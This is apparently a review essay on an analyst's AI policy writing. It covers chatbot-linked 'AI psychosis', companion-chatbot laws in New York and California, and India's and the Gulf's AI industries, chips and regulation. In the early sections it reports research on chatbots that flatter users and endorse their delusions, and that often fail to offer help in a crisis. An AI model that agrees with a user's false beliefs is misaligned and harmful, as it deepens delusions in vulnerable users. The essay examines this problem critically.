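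In practice the ban may do less than these examples suggest. The guidelines call for a narrow reading, and a regulator would have to show a plausible link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm, which is difficult when the user was already ill. A summary by the law firm Arthur Cox lists companion systems designed only to increase user engagement among those unlikely to cause significant harm. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people covers vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, so loneliness alone would probably not qualify. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement. Yadav overlooked the strongest legal tool, but its effectiveness was still unproven.

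### What the evidence suggests

"AI psychosis" is a press label, not a diagnosis. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Ragy Girgis describes it mainly as reinforcement, in which a chatbot's agreement strengthens a person's existing conviction in an unusual idea. Once conviction reaches 100 per cent, the idea is a fixed delusion, which he regards as irreversible. He thinks the average user has little to fear. Suleyman disagreed in a post quoted in The Week's *AI Psychosis* (2025), writing that the problem was not confined to people already at risk. Girgis can draw on clinical experience, but neither man had good data on who is affected.

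No one knows how common the problem is, either. Girgis put the number of reported cases in the double digits, among hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be more than half a million people. That figure includes people who would have been ill without a chatbot, so it does not measure the harm chatbots cause. The cases known from newspapers and lawsuits are almost certainly an undercount.

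Dohnány and eight co-authors (2025) propose a mechanism by which chatbots and mental illness could reinforce each other. Chatbots tend to agree with users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, and they adapt to what a user has written. A suspicious user gets a sympathetic answer, grows more certain and writes something stronger, and the chatbot then adapts to that. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested part of this loop by running eight models through 16 scripted conversations in which a simulated user became steadily more delusional. The models offered a safety intervention in about a third of the turns that called for one, and did worse when the user only hinted at the danger. Because the users were simulated and newer models may behave better, the study shows that the guardrails were weak but not how often people come to harm.

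Both papers treat chatbots' agreement with users as a greater danger than their appearance of consciousness. A chatbot can tell a man that he is the Messiah without ever claiming to have feelings. Yadav mentions agreeableness in passing, as well as the pressure on companies to keep users engaged, but none of his proposals deals directly with sycophancy.

### Yadav's proposals and the first companion laws

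Yadav wants developers to define sensitive conversations broadly and to limit emotional language in them. Some evidence supports this. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in 2025 that models trained to sound warmer made more errors and were more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs, especially when the user seemed sad. Still, a sudden change to a cold tone could drive away someone in crisis. Girgis recommends a gentle reply in which the chatbot explains that it cannot confirm what the user believes, suggests seeking help and gives numbers to call. A rule against endorsing delusions would address the problem more directly than a rule against warmth.

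He also proposes frequent "grounding disclaimers" in conversations that last more than 24 hours. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not communicating with a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, sets the same interval for users the operator knows are minors, and also requires a suggestion to take a break. Three hours is better than 24, since a person can come to harm in a single evening.

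Girgis also favours frequent reminders, but they may not help the people Yadav worries about. Yadav's example is Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google fired in 2022 after he publicly claimed that its LaMDA model was sentient. Lemoine knew that LaMDA was a computer program. Telling users that they are talking to an AI corrects the belief that the chatbot is human but does little to change the belief that it is conscious.

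Yadav would also require companion apps to have in-house mental health advisers who monitor the system. Neither state requires this, though both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Advisers could improve a product's design and review its failures, but they could not read millions of conversations. A rule for companion apps might also miss general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the product his commentary starts with. California's law may cover them, because it defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs.

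His last demand is that developers keep logs of conversations that triggered a safeguard and publish when they update their safety protocols. Publishing the update dates would take little effort and would help researchers connect a rise in harm to a change in a model. The logs are more troublesome because they would hold some of the most private things people write. From July 2027, California will instead collect annual counts of how often operators referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone. Counts are safer to keep, but investigators could learn little from them about why a safeguard failed, so they would probably still need access to some conversations under strict limits.

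### Whether a chatbot may claim to feel

Yadav's strictest proposal is that AI models should "never indicate subjective experience, sense of self, or identity". Read literally, this would stop a chatbot from identifying itself as an AI, but the EU's disclosure rule is meant to ensure that users are told this. He presumably means a personal identity, like that of a human friend.

Suleyman also wants developers to avoid making AI appear conscious, but for a somewhat different reason. Robarts (2025), in *AI psychosis sees users 'co-creating delusions with technology'*, quotes him as saying his central worry is that people will believe in the illusion strongly enough to campaign for AI rights, model welfare and even AI citizenship. Yadav expects such debates to spread, but his main concern is the user's health. In podcast comments that Robarts reports in the same article, the psychiatrist Hamilton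 Morrin also calls for safeguards against the appearance of consciousness, so the proposal has some clinical support that doesn't depend on views about AI rights.

Suleyman's position depends on his view that AI systems are not conscious. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. In October 2026 it announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards them, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). If Anthropic is right to be uncertain, a developer that trains a model to deny all experience is training it to make a claim that nobody knows to be true.

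A chatbot's claim to have experiences is poor evidence that it does, because models learn from human writing and developers then train them on how to talk about themselves. A narrower rule could forbid a companion app to tell a lonely user that it misses her, but still allow a model asked directly about consciousness to explain that the matter is unsettled. This would remove the claims most likely to deepen dependence without requiring regulators to decide whether machines can feel.

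## AI policy for India, the Gulf and the Global South

Yadav's work on India and the Gulf states deals more with the supply of AI than with rules for it. He examines who owns the data, chips and models, and what a country can do when it owns few of them. India and the Gulf states buy much of their AI from abroad, as does the EU, which can write rules for foreign AI companies because they want its customers. He began with India, in a joint paper published two months after the government approved its national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission.

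### India's position in 2024

*Digital Dreams, Real Challenges* (Nandi and Yadav, 2024) examines eight conditions for an AI industry: data, computing power, finance, skilled workers, regulation, risk management, foreign partnerships and research. Nandi and Yadav mainly argue that a shortage of one causes a shortage of the next. A start-up that needs data in an Indian language often has to collect it from scratch. Venture investors rarely pay for years of data collection, so the start-up builds on an existing foreign model, which may suit its users poorly.

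India has plenty of data, they write, but different institutions hold it in incompatible formats, and little of it has the labels developers need. No Indian language was among the ten most common online. To help fill the gap, the IT ministry had built Bhashini, a translation platform, and AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, had assembled 251 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text in 22 languages.

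The gap in computing power was wider than Nandi and Yadav suggest. They compare AIRAWAT, an Indian AI supercomputer with a peak speed of about 13 petaflops (13 million billion calculations a second), with an American machine at 23.5 petaflops and a Chinese one at 61.4. But the leading machine at the time, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had passed 1,000 petaflops in 2022.

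The figures on India's AI workforce are mixed. The country was short of an estimated 213,000 AI professionals, and many of its engineers went abroad for doctorates. Yet its workers had the highest "AI skill penetration" in the world, at 3.23 times the global average. That measure is based on the skills people list on LinkedIn, so it partly reflects how they describe themselves. Indian developers contributed 24 per cent of AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but their projects received the fewest "stars", which are similar to likes, of the countries compared.

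India's most obvious weakness in AI was funding. Private investors put US$3.24 billion into Indian AI companies in 2022, compared with $47.4 billion in the United States and $13.4 billion in China. The Indian government had set aside about $1.2 billion for its AI mission.

Nandi and Yadav recommend "collaborative self-reliance", in which India uses its strengths, works with others on what it lacks and builds its own infrastructure over time. They want common standards for government data, public money for models that venture capital will not fund, support for open-source developers, better research posts to keep talent at home, and standards for managing AI risks. They also ask for a roadmap with dates for moving from foreign to Indian technology.

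The roadmap matters most, because the two halves of their slogan can conflict. Bhashini ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and each service an agency builds there makes it more expensive to move later. A plan with dates would require the government to decide which dependencies to end first and which to accept. The paper leaves that choice to the government and does not rank its recommendations.

### Compute and models since then

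India's AI mission launched in 2024 with a target of 10,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and the total grew past 34,000 in May 2025. Yadav's mid-year survey for ORF Middle East (2026) mistakenly gives roughly 34,000 as the number at launch. An official expert group had recommended 3,000 petaflops of AI computing. One Nvidia H100, the most common chip in the mission's first batch, performs about one petaflop of the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so India has passed the recommended capacity several times over.

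That total is still small by Gulf standards. Yadav (2025) reported in *The Future of Global A.I* that the Emirati company G42 had secured 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. This overstates G42's share, because the preliminary terms gave about four-fifths of the chips to American companies, but G42 would still get about 100,000 a year.

Indian developers have also begun to train their own large models. In February 2026, Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, presented a model with 105 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which it had trained on the mission's chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), about 1,700 firms in India's sovereign AI sector have raised more than $5.5 billion since 2024, but heavy spending on chip manufacturing and data centres has had limited results so far.

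India's share of the world's AI papers has also grown, from 5.56 per cent in 2021 to 7.6 per cent now, slightly above the American share, according to Yadav's survey. He warns that publishing papers does not by itself produce frontier models, and the American lead in models supports his point.

In 2024, Nandi and Yadav discussed the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a consent system for sharing personal data. The Indian government has since returned to the idea. Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) reported in October that the IT ministry had published a handbook on using the system for AI training. The handbook is a modest step towards the common standards Nandi and Yadav wanted, and its value will depend on whether ministries and companies adopt it.

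### India's delayed AI law

Nandi and Yadav approved of India's "deliberative" approach to regulation, which they thought would protect young companies. In March 2024 the IT ministry had told large technology companies to seek permission before releasing "under-tested" AI, but within weeks it dropped the requirement and asked for labels on AI-generated content. Nandi and Yadav expected a proposed Digital India Act to define and regulate high-risk systems.

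In November 2025 the Indian government took a softer approach, issuing voluntary governance guidelines that rely mainly on existing laws and propose new bodies to coordinate policy. In the joint chapter "Brave New World" (*Technology*), Sarma, Bag and colleagues, including Yadav, expected such documents to give the Global South more weight in AI governance in 2026. They list "responsible innovation" among the Indian principles, but the government's own heading was "Innovation over Restraint", which gives innovation priority instead of just calling for care.

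The government did act on deepfakes in February 2026, when it amended its internet rules to require labels on synthetic media and give platforms three hours to remove unlawful material after an official order.

By the autumn ministers wanted to go further. On 8 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described it as the basis for a "techno-legal" framework, Indian officials' term for combining legal duties with technical safeguards. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) said the paper's main concerns were AI safety and deepfakes, and Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, added skills and inclusion. On 23 October Vaishnaw said AI's risks now warranted a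 law, although the government had said months earlier it did not need one covering all sectors, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted.

The consultation paper has not appeared. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced models. The ministry could have published its questions and revised them later, since a consultation only asks for views. New models may well have raised questions that officials had not considered in October, but more will arrive next year. Deliberation looked sensible in 2024, when India had few models of its own and the risks were less pressing, but it is harder to defend now that the minister responsible says the country needs a law.

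### Regulatory sandboxes in the UAE

In "AI innovation in the UAE", a January 2025 commentary for ORF Middle East, Yadav recommends regulatory sandboxes as a temporary answer to the problem of rules that lag behind technology. The idea came from finance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* dates the first sandbox to Britain in 2015 and cites a 2025 count of 31 national sandboxes focused on AI.

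A firm usually applies with a product that existing rules obstruct or do not clearly cover. The regulator selects a small group of applicants and agrees with each firm on what it may test, with which data and for how long. It may also waive some requirements. The OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* describes this waiver as covering specific legal provisions or compliance processes, so the rest of the law still applies. The firm then tests the product under supervision and documents how it works, how it handles personal data and what the firm has done about bias. Afterwards the regulator decides whether the product can go on sale and can use the results to improve the rules.

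Britain's AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox for medical devices. Yadav likes its narrow focus because officials can define the risks of a diagnostic tool in advance and keep a clinician involved. He expects the UAE to open its sandboxes to a wider range of developers and suggests it combine broad schemes with narrow ones.

Yadav acknowledges that sandboxes have drawbacks. The Airlock took only five participants, and a 2021 programme in Dubai took twelve out of several hundred. If governments expand their sandboxes to meet demand, supervision may suffer. Companies can also go "forum shopping" for the most permissive regulator, and states that compete for them may keep lowering their standards. Yadav therefore wants sandboxes to lead to permanent legislation that is compatible with other countries' rules. He also proposes sunset clauses, under which a product that had passed through a sandbox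 would need reauthorisation after a fixed period.

These are good proposals, but they only partly answer the objection that sandboxes favour firms over the public. The firm gets advice from the regulator, a faster route to market and often more investment. If a hospital tests a faulty triage system under relaxed rules, patients bear much of the risk. Yadav mentions consumer protection but does not say whether people must consent to being part of a test, who should compensate those it harms, or whether the regulator should publish the results. The EU's AI Act leaves firms liable for damage to others during sandbox tests, and the UAE could copy that rule without slowing the tests much.

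One of his examples is also doubtful. Core42, a subsidiary of G42, had announced a "regulated technology environment" for advanced Nvidia chips, and Yadav treats it as a sandbox. He says himself that the company's priorities were to comply with American export restrictions and keep "technological sovereignty". Such an arrangement may stop chips from reaching the wrong users, which is security in his terms, but it does not test whether a product is safe for the public.

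The UAE already had some of what Yadav proposed. The UAE Government's *Regulatory sandboxes in the UAE* page lists a telecoms sandbox from 2023 and RegLab, a scheme for developing future laws on new technology. Officials have since become more ambitious. Dubai Future Foundation's *The Sandbox Perspective* (2026) argues that sandboxes can change whole systems of rules if governments treat them as more than one-off pilots. The foundation is promoting Dubai's own programme, so its paper is not independent evidence that the approach works. The Atlantic Council's *The New Playbook for AI Leadership* (2026) praises the UAE's rapid progress but calls its regulatory coherence "incipient" and says the country needs stronger ethical safeguards. This criticism is close to Yadav's complaint about a "patchwork of decrees".

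### A coalition to bypass ASML

In April 2026 Yadav and Khush Advani, a research assistant at ORF, proposed a joint way for the UAE and India to gain control of AI hardware, which better rules would not give them. ORF Middle East published the proposal as *ASML Bottleneck*, and ORF America lists it as "Beyond ASML". ASML, a Dutch company based in Veldhoven, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

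Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. To print the finest patterns with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, a chipmaker has to print the same layer several times, which costs more and causes more defects. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres and can print those patterns in one exposure. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but TSMC needs ASML's machines to do so. ASML in turn needs American components, which helped Washington press the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China.

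Yadav and Advani want four middle powers to build an alternative. Japan would supply materials, especially photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that coat the silicon. South Korea would test the machines in its factories and bring them up to commercial scale. The UAE would provide long-term capital through state-backed investors such as MGX, and its data centres would buy the chips. India, which has a fifth of the world's chip designers, would provide a large market and engineers for a joint design centre.

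The proposal is least developed on the hardest engineering, the light source and mirrors of an EUV machine. The machine makes its light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of tin and guides it with extremely smooth mirrors in a vacuum. ASML gets the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. The proposal does not assign any of the four countries a role in replacing these parts. India's chip designers mostly work on circuits, which takes different skills from building the optics and precision machinery that print chips.

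Japan's experience is the most relevant, and it is discouraging. Nikon and Canon once competed with ASML and worked on EUV, but neither brought an EUV machine to market. ASML shipped demonstration machines in 2006, and high-volume production with EUV began only around 2019. South Korea also has reasons for caution, because Samsung and SK Hynix depend on ASML's machines and would have to risk time and factory space on a rival machine that might never work.

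Yadav and Advani cite China as evidence that sustained investment can get around a bottleneck. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built an EUV prototype. It could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips, and the team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. China's example supports the claim that export controls encourage self-reliance, but it also suggests that a coalition without China's budget and central direction would need well over a decade.

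Under its present strategy, India is becoming a customer of ASML, the company that Yadav and Advani want it to help replace. They say that ASML's search for Indian partners shows the country is ready for a larger role. Bhandari (2026), in *India's Semiconductor Ecosystem Is Maturing—and ASML Is Taking Notice*, also treats ASML's agreement with Tata Electronics as a sign of progress. But the same Carnegie Endowment commentary links ASML's interest in India to the company's need to sell more DUV machines, particularly if the United States restricts sales to China.

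Yadav's other work is more cautious. In *Bytes and Bubbles*, an April 2025 ORF Middle East commentary on the dot-com parallel, he advises emerging markets to strengthen their place in parts of the supply chain instead of chasing frontier models. His 2026 ORF Middle East chapter on technology sovereignty says that control of the "foundation layer", which includes chips and lithography, is "not on offer" to middle powers in the near term. This is partly compatible with "Beyond ASML", because the chapter considers what single economies can do and the coalition would be a long project. Yet even "Beyond ASML" calls supporting materials and software a more realistic way in than building scanners. The better version of the idea seems to be a coalition that expands those supplies, since it could gain bargaining power years before it had a working machine.

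The war between Iran and the US and Israel has made any Gulf-backed plan more expensive. Yadav reports in a mid-year survey that strikes on Ras Laffan in Qatar disrupted supplies of helium, which chipmakers use for cooling, and that the shortage affected Samsung and SK Hynix. Insurance for Gulf shipping has also become several times more expensive.

### Access to models and the power of users

Most countries will keep depending on foreign models while they wait for better options. Yadav's May 2026 commentary for ORF Middle East, "After Project Glasswing", examined Anthropic's decision to give only about 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The White House then blocked a plan to expand the group to 120. Banks and regulators in Europe, India and Singapore worried about attacks using such a model, but they could not compel an American company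 to let them use it for defence.

In his mid-year survey, Yadav writes that India gained access to Glasswing in late May, but that on 12 June the White House ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos and its commercial version, Fable, to Americans. Even a brief restriction is a serious problem for a bank that has built its defences around the model.

Yadav advises governments to keep the option of switching suppliers. Open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, are one way to do so. He judges the Chinese ones good enough for most business tasks, and DeepSeek's V4 cost about a seventh as much as a leading Anthropic model. He warns that the training data stay secret and a model may contain hidden flaws, so buyers exchange one dependency for another. The new dependency is less serious, though, because a supplier can cut off a hosted model overnight, while a downloaded copy keeps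 working even if the developer stops updating it.

The survey also finds some bargaining power in the Global South's huge number of users. About 100 million people in India use ChatGPT each week, more than in any other country except the United States. Yadav concedes that these users bring in less revenue than Americans or Europeans and that their governments have not yet used those numbers to gain influence. Doing so would be difficult, because if a government carried out a threat to block a popular service, its own citizens and businesses would suffer first. Buying jointly or setting common conditions for access to several markets would be a more credible use of that power.

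In "The UAE-Africa digital nexus", for ORF Middle East, Yadav proposes that the UAE invest in African data centres, start-ups and training, and he takes seriously the fear of "digital colonisation" by foreign companies. He says less about why an Emirati investor would be less likely than an American or Chinese one to take control of African data.

### AI and authoritarian rule in the Gulf

Critics worry that the Gulf's AI programmes will entrench authoritarian rule. AI analysis of messages, faces and movements lets a small security service watch far more people than its officers could follow. AI revenue could also fund the state, as oil revenue has, without making rulers answer to taxpayers. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has competitive national elections or a free press that could expose abuse.

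The concern has a basis in the UAE's record. In 2016, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, with spyware sold to governments. Its researchers thought the UAE government was probably responsible. The authorities arrested Mansoor the next year, and he remains in prison. The country's AI industry also has close ties to its security leadership. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX. This record and these ties make independent oversight more important, although they don't show that any particular data centre is used for repression, and Gulf governments also use AI for health care and public services.

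Yadav does not address this criticism in his essays on the Gulf. He lists a "permissive regulatory environment" among the UAE's advantages, and his chapter on sovereignty treats data mainly as something that foreign companies and governments might exploit. Storing data in the UAE may increase the danger for an Emirati dissident, because the state can reach it more easily.

The omission also affects his argument about vendors. He regards AI companies' limits on military and security uses as a loss of sovereignty for the countries that buy their models. His main example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which was partly about the company's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance. In a country where courts and newspapers cannot stop such surveillance, a foreign supplier's refusal may be one of the few protections people have. That protection is weak because a government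 can switch to an open-weight model with no supplier to object, and Yadav's advice to keep exit options open would make switching easier.
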